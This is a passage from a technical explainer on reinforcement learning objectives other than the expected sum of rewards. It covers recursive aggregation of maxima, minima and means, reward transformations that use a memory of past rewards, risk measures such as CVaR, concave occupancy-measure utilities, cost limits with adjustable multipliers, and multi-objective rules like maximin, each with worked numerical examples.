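Applying the conversion to $\tau^\pi(s)$ gives the value of the state. If the update is $r + \gamma m$, the result is the ordinary Bellman equation. Tang and colleagues derive the general version with a technique from functional programming called fusion. Fusion merges a function that produces a list with one that consumes it, so the program never has to store the list of rewards.

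The equation has a separate case for the end of a run. Reinforcement learning often represents the end as a state where the agent receives a reward of 0 forever. Those zeros don't affect a sum, but they would change the minimum of the rewards 3, 3, 3 to 0.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step it moves one entry towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

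Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the entry moves. Tang and colleagues make three changes. The table holds statistics instead of Q-values, the agent applies the conversion to them before comparing actions, and the target becomes

$$r \triangleright \tau(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \text{conversion}\big(r \triangleright \tau(s',a')\big)$$

For the discounted maximum, the target is $\max(r, \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'))$. For the mean, each entry holds a length and a sum. The agent explores as before. Tang and colleagues similarly adapt two algorithms that use neural networks, so that the network that normally predicts values predicts statistics instead.

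### When the estimates settle on one answer

The true statistics always satisfy the generalised Bellman equation, but other numbers may satisfy it too. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 and always leads back to itself. Without discounting, its maximum reward $V$ must satisfy $V = \max(1, V)$, which holds for every $V \geq 1$. An estimate that starts at 5 will stay there. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the equation is $V = \max(1, 0.9V)$, and its only solution is 1. The estimate then falls from 5 to 4.5, then 4.05, and eventually reaches 1.

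Tang and colleagues give a general condition that rules out false solutions. The update must be a contraction, which means that it shrinks the distance $d$ between any two sets of statistics by at least a fixed factor:

$$d(r \triangleright \tau_1,\ r \triangleright \tau_2) \le k\, d(\tau_1, \tau_2), \qquad 0 \le k < 1$$

The discounted sum, maximum and minimum all meet this condition with $k = \gamma$. The mean doesn't meet it if $d$ is the difference between two means. One reward of 4 and three rewards of 4 both have a mean of 4, so the distance between them is 0. If the update puts a reward of 0 before each, the means become 2 and 3, and the distance grows to 1.

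If a fixed policy's runs always end and nothing happens by chance, this failure is harmless, because working back from the end gives only one answer. The condition matters more for runs that could go on forever.

The median doesn't fit the scheme, because the program cannot compute it from a fixed number of statistics. For example, the rewards 1, 5 and 9 have the same median as 4, 5 and 6, but if the next two rewards are both 10, the median becomes 9 in the first case and 6 in the second. The program can't tell in advance which rewards will end up in the middle, so it has to store them all. Tang and colleagues note that approximate methods exist for estimating the median of a long stream of numbers, but their theory doesn't cover these. A designer could also avoid the problem by allowing only a few reward values, such as one to five stars, since the program would then only need to count how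 often each one occurs.

### A better ending can make a worse run

An agent that can evaluate a policy one reward at a time can't always find the best policy that way. The usual method picks the best continuation from each later state and then works backwards. This requires the update to preserve order, so that if one continuation is at least as good as another, it stays at least as good when both follow the same reward. Sums, maxima and minima have this property. With a maximum, an earlier reward of 6 makes continuations with maxima of 3 and 5 equally good, but no earlier reward can reverse their order.

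If an agent optimises the mean of its rewards, counting the rewards it has already received can reverse its ranking of two paths. Suppose an agent receives 0 for its first step and arrives at a junction. One path gives a reward of 4 and ends, and the other gives 3.9 three times. The first path has the higher mean from the junction onwards (4 against 3.9), but the lower mean over the whole episode (2 against 2.925).

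| Path from the junction | Mean from the junction | Mean of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Short: 4 | 4 | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 |
| Long: 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 | 3.9 | (0 + 11.7)/4 = 2.925 |

An agent that starts at the junction should take the short path, but one that arrives there from the start should take the long path, because the extra rewards dilute the 0. No policy that depends only on the current state can do both.

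The modified Q-learning algorithm handles this case badly. When it updates the estimate for the start, it includes the first reward of 0 in its comparison of the two paths, so it selects the long one and stores a mean of 2.925. At the junction, the agent compares the paths without that 0 and takes the short one, which gives a mean of 2 from the start. The stored estimate therefore stays too high, however long the agent trains.

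The conditions in the paper don't solve this problem. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, and their optimality equation assumes that such a policy exists, but in this example none does. An appendix adds a condition relating order to distance. If one set of statistics ranks between two others, it must be no further from either than they are from each other. Together with contraction, this ensures that the optimality equation has only one solution, but it doesn't require the update to preserve order.

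Tang and colleagues point out that an earlier method by Cui and Yu works only with updates that preserve order, and they present their own as more general. That claim is fair for evaluating a policy, but finding the best policy still requires either order-preserving updates or a memory.

Other aggregations have the same weakness. Suppose the designer wants steady rewards, and therefore a low variance. After a first reward of 0, the agent can continue with rewards of 5 and 5 or with rewards of 0 and 2. Judged alone, the first continuation looks better because its variance is 0, while the second's is 1. But the variances of the whole runs are about 5.6 and 0.9, so the second continuation is better. The mean avoids this problem if all runs have the same length and nothing happens by chance, but then maximising it is the same as maximising the sum. These examples show only that the method can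 fail, and several aggregations produced the intended behaviour in the experiments.

### Averages and maxima don't commute

Random rewards cause a different problem, because the expected maximum of the rewards can differ from the maximum of their expectations. Suppose a run has two independent rewards, each equally likely to be 1 or -1. At least one of them is 1 in three quarters of runs, so the expected maximum is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.5$. But each reward has an expectation of 0, so the maximum of the expectations is 0. This problem doesn't arise with a sum, since the expected sum and the sum of the expectations are both 0.

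The difference can change which policy is best. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) describes an agent that always receives a reward of 6 and then chooses between two options. A gamble gives 12 or 0 with equal probability, and a steadier option gives 9 or 7 with equal probability. The designer wants the highest expected maximum reward.

| Second step | Expected second reward | Expected maximum of the run |
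|---|---|---|
| Gamble: 12 or 0 | 6 | (12 + 6)/2 = 9 |
| Steadier option: 9 or 7 | 8 | (9 + 7)/2 = 8 |

The gamble is better, because the agent keeps its 6 even if the gamble pays nothing. An algorithm that records only the expected later reward records 6 for the gamble and 8 for the steadier option, so it chooses the steadier one.

Tang and colleagues argue that the expected maximum and the maximum of the expectations are both useful objectives, and that which to use depends on the application. For a designer who wants the expected maximum, they suggest storing the whole probability distribution of the statistics in each state instead of one set of numbers. The agent then updates every possible outcome and takes the average at the end. In the example, including the first reward changes the gamble's outcomes from 12 and 0 to 12 and 6, which gives the correct average of 9.

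A full distribution is enough to evaluate a policy correctly, but not always enough to choose one. An agent that considers only future rewards will compare averages of 6 and 8 and choose the steadier option. To choose correctly, it must also account for the reward of 6 it has already received.

Chance also affects the mean. Suppose half of all runs give a single reward of 4, and the other half give three rewards of 0. The means are 4 and 0, so the expected mean is 2. Q-learning averages over different runs, so its estimates of the length and sum would both settle around 2, and the conversion would give a mean of 1.

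Tang and colleagues leave much of the theory for random environments to future work, including when the updates are contractions and how to rank distributions of statistics. This is a large gap because most environments involve chance. Tang and colleagues note that even for ordinary discounted sums, earlier research found that the optimality update shrinks differences between expected values but not between whole distributions.

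### Earlier attempts at maxima and minima

Researchers had run into the problem with chance several times before. In 2006, Kian Hong Quah and Chai Quek published a learning rule for maximising the largest reward in a run, which Veviurko and colleagues describe as the first attempt. The rule was wrong because it swapped the expectation and the maximum.

In 2020, Sai Krishna Gottipati and colleagues corrected the mistake and proved that their version converges. They applied it to generating molecules. Their rule keeps one value per state and action, and averages the following target over the possible next states:

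$$\max\big(r,\ \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

The Q-value inside the maximum is an average over later events, and averaging obscures the chance of an unusually large reward. Veviurko and colleagues show that the rule can therefore underestimate the expected maximum, but is exact when neither the environment nor the policy is random. Nägele and colleagues describe the 2020 method as a rediscovery of the 2006 algorithm, and they agree that it can fail when outcomes are random.

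Researchers in robot safety independently developed similar methods. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues used a maximum to keep a system from breaking its constraints, because one serious violation matters no matter how well the rest of the run goes. Their theory also assumed that nothing happens by chance.

In 2023, Wei Cui and Wei Yu extended Q-learning to objectives that a program can track by updating a single number. One example is the minimum reward, which matters in network routing because the slowest link limits the whole connection. They proved that their version of Q-learning converges in deterministic environments and showed why it can fail in random ones.

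Veviurko and colleagues solved the problem for the maximum by adding a number $y$ to the state, which records the largest reward so far. The value of a state is then the expected maximum of $y$ and all the discounted rewards still to come:

$$V^\pi(s,y) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(y,\ r_0,\ \gamma r_1,\ \gamma^2 r_2,\ \dots)\,\big|\, s_0 = s\big]$$

After each step, $y$ becomes $\max(r,y)/\gamma$. The division adjusts for discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 6 now is worth as much as a reward of about 6.67 on the next step, so only a larger reward than that would improve the maximum. In the example with the gamble (and $\gamma = 1$), the agent reaches its decision with $y = 6$. It correctly takes the gamble, which gives an expected maximum of 9, compared with 8 for the steadier option. If it had started there with $y = 0$, the gamble would have given only 6, and the steadier option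 would have been the correct choice.

Veviurko and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction even in random environments. But the update works only for the maximum reward, and using it requires changing the learning algorithm.

### Paying the agent for changes in the objective

Nägele and colleagues extend the idea to any function $f$ of the rewards in a run. They also replace the rewards, so the agent can learn with a standard algorithm that still adds them up. After each step, the agent receives the amount by which the step changed the objective:

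$$r'_t = f(r_0, \dots, r_t) - f(r_0, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

The value of $f$ before the first reward is set to zero, so the new rewards add up to $f$ of the whole run, as they did for the maxima in the three-route example. To make the new rewards Markovian, Nägele and colleagues add a memory $h_t$ to the state, with just enough information about the past original rewards to compute the next new reward and update the memory.

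For the minimum, the memory is the smallest reward so far. The first payment is the first reward itself. After that, a new reward $r_t$ changes the minimum from $h_t$ to $\min(h_t, r_t)$, so the payment is

$$\min(h_t, r_t) - h_t = \min(0,\ r_t - h_t)$$

The agent loses points when it sets a new low and otherwise gets nothing. Suppose the rewards are 5, 7, 2 and 4.

| Reward | Smallest reward before this step | Payment | Memory afterwards |
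|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | -3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The payments add up to 2, the smallest reward in the run.

Nägele and colleagues prove that, for every policy that uses the memory, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected value of $f$. Each run has the same probability as before and its new rewards add up to $f$, so the averages match. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the method applies $f$ to each run before averaging. Since the theorem covers all of these policies and not only the best one, the new problem ranks them exactly as the original objective does. Proofs that a standard algorithm converges also carry over.

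### Why the past changes the best action

Nägele and colleagues test whether an agent needs a memory, using a two-step problem where the aim is to maximise the expected minimum of the rewards. The first reward is 1 or -1 with equal probability, and the agent can't influence it. The agent then chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky one, which gives 1 with probability 0.9 and -2 with probability 0.1.

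| First reward | Second action | Expected second payment | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | -1 | 0 |
| 1 | Risky | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (-3) = -0.3 | 0.7 |
| -1 | Safe | 0 | -1 |
| -1 | Risky | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (-1) = -0.1 | -1.1 |

After a first reward of 1, the safe action is sure to lower the minimum to 0, while the risky action will probably leave it at 1, so the agent should take the risky action. After a first reward of -1, the minimum can't rise, so a reward of 1 is worth no more than a reward of 0, and the agent should take the safe action to avoid the chance of -2. This policy has an expected minimum of $(0.7 - 1)/2 = -0.15$.

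An agent without a memory has to treat both situations the same. Nägele and colleagues report that Cui and Yu's method always chooses the safe action, with an expected minimum of -0.5. Part of this poor result comes from counting the end of the run as another reward of 0, which gives the risky action a value of -0.2. If the value at the end is instead $+\infty$, as the initial value for a minimum should be, the risky action is worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.7$ and the agent always chooses it. Its expected minimum is then $(0.7 - 1.1)/2 = -0.2$. This is the best an agent can do without a memory, and it is only 0.05 worse than the -0.15 possible with one.

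A memory also fixes the example with the mean. An agent that reaches the junction after a first reward of 0 remembers one reward with a sum of 0. If it takes the short path, its average rises from 0 to 2, so it receives 2. On the long path, its average rises to 1.95, then 2.6, then 2.925, so it receives 1.95, 0.65 and 0.325, which add up to 2.925. It therefore takes the long path. An agent that starts at the junction has an empty memory, so it compares averages of 4 and 3.9 and takes the short path.

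### How large the memory has to be

An agent could optimise any objective of this kind by remembering every reward, but its state would grow with every step. Nägele and colleagues show that a fixed-size memory is enough exactly when the agent can calculate the objective by updating a fixed number of values after each reward. This is close to the condition for recursive aggregation, except that the calculation runs forwards from the first reward instead of backwards from the last. The median can't be calculated with a fixed-size memory in either direction.

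That condition can be hard to check, so Nägele and colleagues also describe a large group of objectives that are sure to meet it. These objectives depend only on the time step and on $k$ running quantities, each of which the agent updates with a single operation such as adding, multiplying or taking a maximum. The memory needs at most $k+1$ numbers. The product of the rewards needs one, and the Sharpe ratio needs three: the average reward, the average squared reward and the number of steps.

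An agent can also maximise the highest running total of its rewards at any point in a run. This suits searches in which the agent keeps modifying a design and only the best version matters, because making the design temporarily worse on the way to a better one does not lower the agent's score.

Adding even a few remembered numbers to the state can multiply the size of the problem. Suppose a grid has 12 squares and each reward is a whole number from 0 to 9. If the agent has to remember the smallest reward so far, the 12 states become about 120. For the mean over as many as 20 steps, it has to remember the number of steps and the sum, which have 1,911 possible combinations, so there are nearly 23,000 states. Not all of them are reachable, and a neural network doesn't have to learn each one separately, but the agent still has more to learn. Recursive aggregation keeps the original 12 states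 and stores two numbers for each action in each state.

In the 1990s, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove had already converted history-dependent rewards, written as logical formulas about the past, into ordinary ones. Nägele and colleagues say that such methods could in principle find a suitable memory automatically, but only through a calculation over every possible state, which takes a lot of computation. They worked out a small memory by hand for the objectives in their own study.

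### Choosing between the two methods

| | Recursive aggregation | Memory and payments |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent stores | Statistics of future rewards | A record of past rewards |
| What the designer changes | The learning algorithm's update | The states and rewards |
| Which objectives fit | Those with a recursive update | Any function of one run's rewards, if the memory stays manageable |
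| The best policy in a deterministic environment | Reliable if the update preserves order | Reliable |
| Random environments | Largely unsolved for anything but sums | The expected objective is exact |
| Main cost | More numbers to predict in each state | More states |

Recursive aggregation is the better choice if the environment is deterministic and the objective is a maximum or minimum. An example is choosing a route through a known network so that the slowest link on the route is as fast as possible, where adding a memory would only make the problem larger. A memory is safer for a Sharpe ratio, a mean over runs of different lengths, or almost any objective in a random environment, because the theorem of Nägele and colleagues covers these cases, unlike the theory of recursive aggregation.

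When an agent uses a memory, its modified rewards add up to the objective only if the learning algorithm doesn't discount them, and many algorithms discount by default. In the example with rewards of 5, 7, 2 and 4, the modified rewards are 5, 0, -3 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they add up to $5 - 0.81 \times 3 = 2.57$ instead of the minimum, 2. A new low reduces the total by less if it occurs later, so the agent has a reason to postpone its lowest rewards. Nägele and colleagues present their proof without discounting and say that extending it is straightforward, but a designer who only adds the memory and keeps the usual discount factor will get a different objective.

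The agent also has to keep track of its rewards after training, because its best action depends on them. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot in a real building may have no sensor for the quantity that the simulator used to calculate its reward, so it can't update its memory. A policy trained by recursive aggregation needs only the current state.

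## How are risk, limits and several goals built into the objective?

An agent with a memory can maximise almost any quantity it can calculate from the rewards of one run. When chance is involved, one policy can produce many different runs, so the designer also has to decide how to weigh the good runs against the bad. An ordinary agent averages over the runs, but a designer who wants caution, a limit on some unwanted effect or a balance between several goals needs a different rule.

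### Measures of risk

A designer can make the agent more cautious by applying a concave utility function to each return before averaging. In the earlier choice between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0, the gamble has the higher average return, at 5.5. With the square root as the utility function, the certain return scores $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the gamble scores $0.5\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$, so the agent takes the certain return.

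Another option is the exponential risk measure:

$$U_\lambda(G) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda G}\big]$$

A negative $\lambda$ makes the agent cautious, a positive one makes it seek risk, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 the measure approaches the average. With $\lambda = -0.2$, the certain return still scores 5, while the gamble scores

$$\frac{1}{-0.2}\log\frac{e^{-2.2} + 1}{2} \approx 2.94$$

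The agent would therefore swap the gamble for any guaranteed return above 2.94. The designer has to choose $\lambda$, and small differences can matter. In this example, the agent takes the gamble if $\lambda = -0.03$ and refuses it if $\lambda = -0.04$. The right value also depends on the units, because multiplying every reward by ten means dividing $\lambda$ by ten to get the same choices.

A designer who mainly fears the worst runs can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction $\tau$ of runs:

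$$\text{CVaR}_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau q(t)\,dt$$

Here $q(t)$ is the quantile function, so $q(0.1)$ is the return that separates the worst tenth of runs from the rest. With $\tau = 0.5$ the gamble scores 0, because the worst half of its runs return nothing. With $\tau = 0.75$ it scores about 3.67, and with $\tau = 1$ it scores the ordinary average of 5.5. The designer chooses $\tau$, and the agent then ignores how good the runs outside the worst fraction $\tau$ are.

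*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) also describes the opposite measure, the average over the best runs. It suits tasks such as discovering new algorithms, where one exceptional result is very valuable and people can discard the bad ones.

### Why most cautious agents need a memory

Dynamic programming finds a policy by using a Bellman equation to work backwards from the end of a run. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) asked which measures of the return it can optimise exactly. They assumed that runs have a fixed length, that rewards are not discounted and that the agent sees only the current state and the time. They found that the only continuous measures it can optimise exactly are the average and the exponential risk measure (which they call generalised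 means), and any measure that ranks policies the same way as one of these.

The proof starts from two properties that such a measure must have. One is that adding the same amount to two options never reverses their order. An agent that works backwards chooses its later actions without knowing what it will have earned by then, so those earnings must not affect its choice. The square root lacks this property. Suppose the agent has already earned 100 when it is offered the gamble. The certain option now scores $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$ and the gamble scores $(\sqrt{111} + \sqrt{100})/2 \approx 10.27$, so the agent should take the gamble it would have refused at the start. Under the exponential measure, both scores rise by 100, so their order stays the same.

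The measure must also satisfy the independence axiom, so mixing in a third option can't change which of two options is better. CVaR violates this axiom, as an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues shows. Suppose $\tau = 0.5$, so CVaR averages the worst half of returns, and the agent chooses between a safe action that returns 0 and a risky one that returns -1 or 2 with equal probability. The safe action scores 0 and the risky one scores -1. If a coin toss comes first, the agent gets 2 and the run ends on heads, while on tails it faces the same choice. If it then takes the safe action, the worst half of its runs return 0. If it takes the risky one, a quarter of its runs return -1 and the rest return 2, so the worst half average 0.5. The possible return on heads therefore makes the risky action score higher, even though the agent chooses only after tails.

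The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that any continuous measure that passes the second test must rank policies by the average of some utility function. Marthe and colleagues show that only linear and exponential utility functions also pass the first test.

The exponential measure has its own Bellman equation, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson published in 1972. For a reward that doesn't involve chance, it is

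$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\lambda \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}$$

The only change is in how the agent averages over next states, and a version of Q-learning uses the same rule. Discounting complicates this because the agent then needs a different risk parameter at each time step.

Distributional reinforcement learning, which stores the whole distribution of future returns for each state, helps evaluate a fixed policy but doesn't add any measures to the list. Marthe and colleagues prove that if the agent approximates each distribution with $N$ numbers, the error in an estimate of CVaR is at most proportional to the square of the run's length divided by $N$.

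### Keeping a running total

These results don't rule out the square root or CVaR for an agent that remembers what it has earned. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used such a memory for CVaR in 2011. Marthe and colleagues say this approach is consistent with their theorem but requires much more computation. The theorem applies to the original states, and adding a running total of rewards changes those states.

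Ávila Pires and colleagues combine this memory with stored distributions. They call the running total the stock, and update it after each reward:

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, the stock is its starting value $c_0$ plus all the rewards so far. For each state and stock, the agent stores the distribution of its future return, and picks the action with the best score for stock and future return combined. In tasks of limited length without discounting, this method can optimise the average of any utility function, including the square root.

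The designer can choose the starting stock. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and scores higher the closer its final stock is to zero. It should collect exactly three apples if it starts with a stock of -3, and two if it starts with -2. One trained agent can therefore carry out many versions of a task. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a neural network in this way to finish the video game Pong with various scores they specified.

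For CVaR, the starting stock solves the problem with the coin toss. The method rests on the identity

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \max_b\Big(b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\,0)\big]\Big)$$

Here $b$ is a benchmark, and the expectation is the average amount by which runs fall short of it. The agent starts with a stock of $-b$ and learns to keep the shortfall small. The table gives the value of the expression in brackets for two benchmarks.

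| Situation | Action | $b = 0$ | $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice on its own | Safe | 0 | -2 |
| Choice on its own | Risky | -1 | -1 |
| Coin toss first | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss first | Risky | -0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the coin toss, the safe action with a benchmark of 0 has the highest value, 0. With it, the risky action with a benchmark of 2 has the highest value, 0.5. The benchmark carries the information about the other branch, so the agent doesn't have to work it out when it chooses. In practice, a program tries benchmarks at regular intervals and keeps the best one. The designer has to choose a wide enough range of benchmarks, and Ávila Pires and colleagues have no general rule for choosing it.

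Discounting narrows the class of objectives further, because multiplying all returns by $\gamma$ must not change which policy ranks higher. Exponential utility fails this condition. If runs can go on forever, the guarantee also requires that the score change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in returns. This excludes the squared distance to a target but not the plain distance.

Some condition of this kind seems necessary. Suppose an agent can either collect a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait a step and receive nothing, and the designer wants to maximise the probability of a positive discounted return. Collecting the reward after any finite delay still gives a positive return, so waiting one more step always looks as good as collecting now. An agent that always breaks this tie by waiting will never collect the reward, and its return will be 0.

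Ávila Pires and colleagues don't know whether their exact condition is necessary, or whether an optimal distribution of returns always exists when runs are discounted and endless. They also leave open whether their method can optimise anything beyond average utilities in that setting, though it can in tasks of limited length. For example, it can handle the rule that every run must return at least zero, under which all policies with any chance of a negative return are equally unacceptable. For average utilities that meet the conditions, an ordinary algorithm would also work, because the designer can reward the agent for each change in utility, much as in the earlier method for minima.

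### Objectives that depend on how often the agent does things

Some goals concern a policy's behaviour across all its runs, such as visiting every part of a building or driving like a particular expert. A designer can write these goals as functions of the occupancy measure $d_\pi(s,a)$.

The ordinary objective is linear in this measure, $d_\pi$, so an action that the agent takes twice as often contributes twice as much to the expected return. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) instead minimises a convex function of $d_\pi$. Other papers maximise a concave utility $F(d_\pi)$, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

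| Goal | Utility to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | $\sum r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a)$ |
| Exploration | $-\sum d_\pi(s,a)\log d_\pi(s,a)$, the entropy, which is highest when visits are evenly spread |
| Imitation | $-\lVert d_\pi - d_E \rVert^2$, where $d_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure |
| A limit on a cost | Reward, subject to $\sum c(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a) \le b$ |

Suppose an expert guard spends 70% of the time in room A and 30% in room B. No fixed reward can make this split the only optimal behaviour, because always staying in one of the rooms would earn at least as much. The same is true of random play in rock, paper, scissors.

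The solution of Zahavy and colleagues is to keep changing the reward. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines, and at every point it equals the tangent there. Since a tangent is linear, it corresponds to an ordinary reward. This turns the problem into a game:

$$\min_{d_\pi}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \big(\lambda \cdot d_\pi - f^*(\lambda)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the convex cost, $\lambda$ is the slope of a tangent, and $f^*(\lambda)$ sets the tangent's height. One player chooses the tangent and gives $-\lambda$ as the reward. The other player, an ordinary learning algorithm, looks for a good policy under that reward. In the guard example, the reward for each room can be the expert's share of time there minus the agent's average share so far.

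| Round | Agent's average share in A before the round | Reward in A | Reward in B | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | A |
| 2 | 1.00 | -0.30 | 0.30 | B |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | -0.20 | A |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.03 | -0.03 | A |
| 5 | 0.75 | -0.05 | 0.05 | B |

After ten rounds the agent has chosen A seven times and B three times. The average of the ten policies is right, although no single one is. To use this average, the agent can pick one of the ten policies at random at the start of each run.

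Zahavy and colleagues show that if both players use suitable algorithms, the gap to the best possible value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee is weaker if the objective isn't convex. For example, when a method trains several policies to behave as differently from one another as possible, the game gives only upper and lower bounds on the best value.

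The designer still has to choose the function and supply what it refers to, such as the expert's behaviour. If they choose entropy, they must also decide what counts as a separate state, because the agent will spread its time across the states they define.

An occupancy measure can also fail to capture risk. Suppose one robot picks up one coin in every run, while another picks up two in half its runs and none in the rest. If picking up either coin counts as the same state and action, both robots visit that state-action pair equally often on average, although their worst runs differ. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) includes risk measures in its list of concave utilities, but to capture the risk in cases like this one, the state would have to record how many coins the robot has collected.

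Çelikok and colleagues mainly study the reverse problem of inferring a person's reward from their behaviour. In their example, a ship's captain could earn 10 at one port and 5 at another, but the route to the better port passes close to dangerous waters. The captain is tired and likely to make mistakes, so they sail to the port worth 5. Çelikok and colleagues model the captain as maximising a concave utility, which is the reward minus a penalty for departing from low-effort habits. A standard method would assume that the captain maximises only expected reward, and would therefore rule out the true rewards.

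### How much data concave objectives need

An algorithm has to know how often its current policy visits every state before it can issue the next reward, and this is hard to estimate when there are many states. Most earlier theory therefore covered only small environments or assumed that the algorithm could already evaluate every action. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) proves that the problem can be solved efficiently in some large environments. The proof assumes that a short list of known features describes each state and action, and that the transition probabilities are a simple function of those features with unknown coefficients.

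Their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Estimate the unknown coefficients from the data.
3. Use them to estimate the occupancy measure, and take the slope of the utility at that point as the new reward.
4. Estimate the value of each action under this reward, with a bonus for actions whose results are still uncertain.
5. Shift the policy towards the actions with higher values.

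If the algorithm collects fresh data for every update, the number of runs it needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$. If it reuses old data, this falls to about $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from an error that depends on which policies it can represent. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many runs with reused data and sixteen times as many with fresh data. Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ in these settings, so replacing a plain reward with a concave utility does not make the number of runs grow faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

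The utility also has to be smooth. Entropy isn't smooth near zero, so the designer has to add a small constant to every visit frequency, and a smaller constant weakens the guarantee. The result doesn't cover neural networks that learn their own features, which most large agents use.

### A limit with a self-adjusting weight

When a designer has several goals, it is often easier to set an acceptable level of some harm than to decide how much each unit of it should count against the reward. Suppose a taxi can drive a fast shift, which earns 10 and includes four risky manoeuvres, or a careful shift, which earns 6 and includes none. The company will accept an average of one risky manoeuvre per shift.

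The standard method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight $\mu$, called a multiplier, and adjusts the weight during training:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - b)\big)$$

$J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ the expected cost, $b$ the limit and $\eta$ a step size. The multiplier rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Zahavy and colleagues extend the method from simple cost limits to any convex constraint. In their game, the player who issues the rewards also sets the multiplier.

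Let $\eta = 0.1$ and start with $\mu = 0$. The taxi prefers the fast shift while $10 - 4\mu > 6$, or $\mu < 1$. Each fast shift is three manoeuvres over the limit and raises $\mu$ by 0.3, while each careful shift is one below it and lowers $\mu$ by 0.1. The multiplier rises to 1.2 over the first four shifts and then stays around 1, with three careful shifts for every fast one. At that ratio, the taxi averages one risky manoeuvre per shift and earns 7 per shift, the most it can earn within the limit.

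No fixed weight would reliably produce this result. With a weight below 1, the taxi always drives fast, and with a weight above 1, it always drives carefully. At exactly 1, it earns the same adjusted reward from every mixture of the two, including mixtures that break the limit. This agrees with the earlier theorem that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several goals only if some weighted sum of those goals can too.

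With the multiplier, the designer doesn't have to set an exchange rate, but someone still has to choose which costs to measure and how much of each is acceptable. The limit also applies only to the average. A quarter of the taxi's shifts contain four risky manoeuvres, and the first four shifts of training all break the limit. If training stops just after a fast shift and the company keeps only the latest policy, that policy breaks the limit on every shift.

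If a limit has to hold on every run, the designer can use the stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues start it at minus the required return and have the agent minimise the average shortfall below that return. The average is zero only if every run meets the requirement (apart from runs with probability zero), so the best policy will meet it whenever that is possible. For an upper limit, the designer penalises any excess instead. The taxi would then drive only careful shifts and earn 6. The method can also trade violations against speed or reward, but the designer then has to choose weights again.

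### Priorities, thresholds and the worst goal

Other rules compare the scores for each goal directly. Suppose an agent has three options. A negative safety score means an option causes damage, and 0 means it causes none.

| Option | Performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 9 | -1 |
| Moderate | 4 | -0.2 |
| Timid | 1 | 0 |

The bold option has the highest plain sum. If safety has strict priority, the agent takes the timid option and gives up 3 points of performance to avoid 0.2 of damage. Maximin, which maximises the lowest score, also selects the timid option. With a threshold, safety still comes first, but only until it reaches a set level. If that level is -0.5, the moderate and timid options both qualify, and the agent takes the moderate one because it performs better.

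Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, wanted a compromise between maximin and a plain sum that wouldn't need a threshold. Their most successful version transforms each score and then adds the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

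Each additional unit of gain adds less to the score than the one before, while each additional unit of loss subtracts more. The bold option scores $2.30 - 1.72 = 0.58$, the moderate one $1.61 - 0.22 = 1.39$ and the timid one 0.69, so the moderate option has the highest score.

| Rule | Option chosen | What the designer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Bold | The weight of each goal |
| Strict priority | Timid | The order of the goals, and how close two scores must be to count as tied |
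| Maximin | Timid | A scale and zero point that make the scores comparable |
| Threshold | Moderate | The order of the goals and the level that is good enough |
| Soft maximin | Moderate | The scale, the zero point and the shape of the curve |

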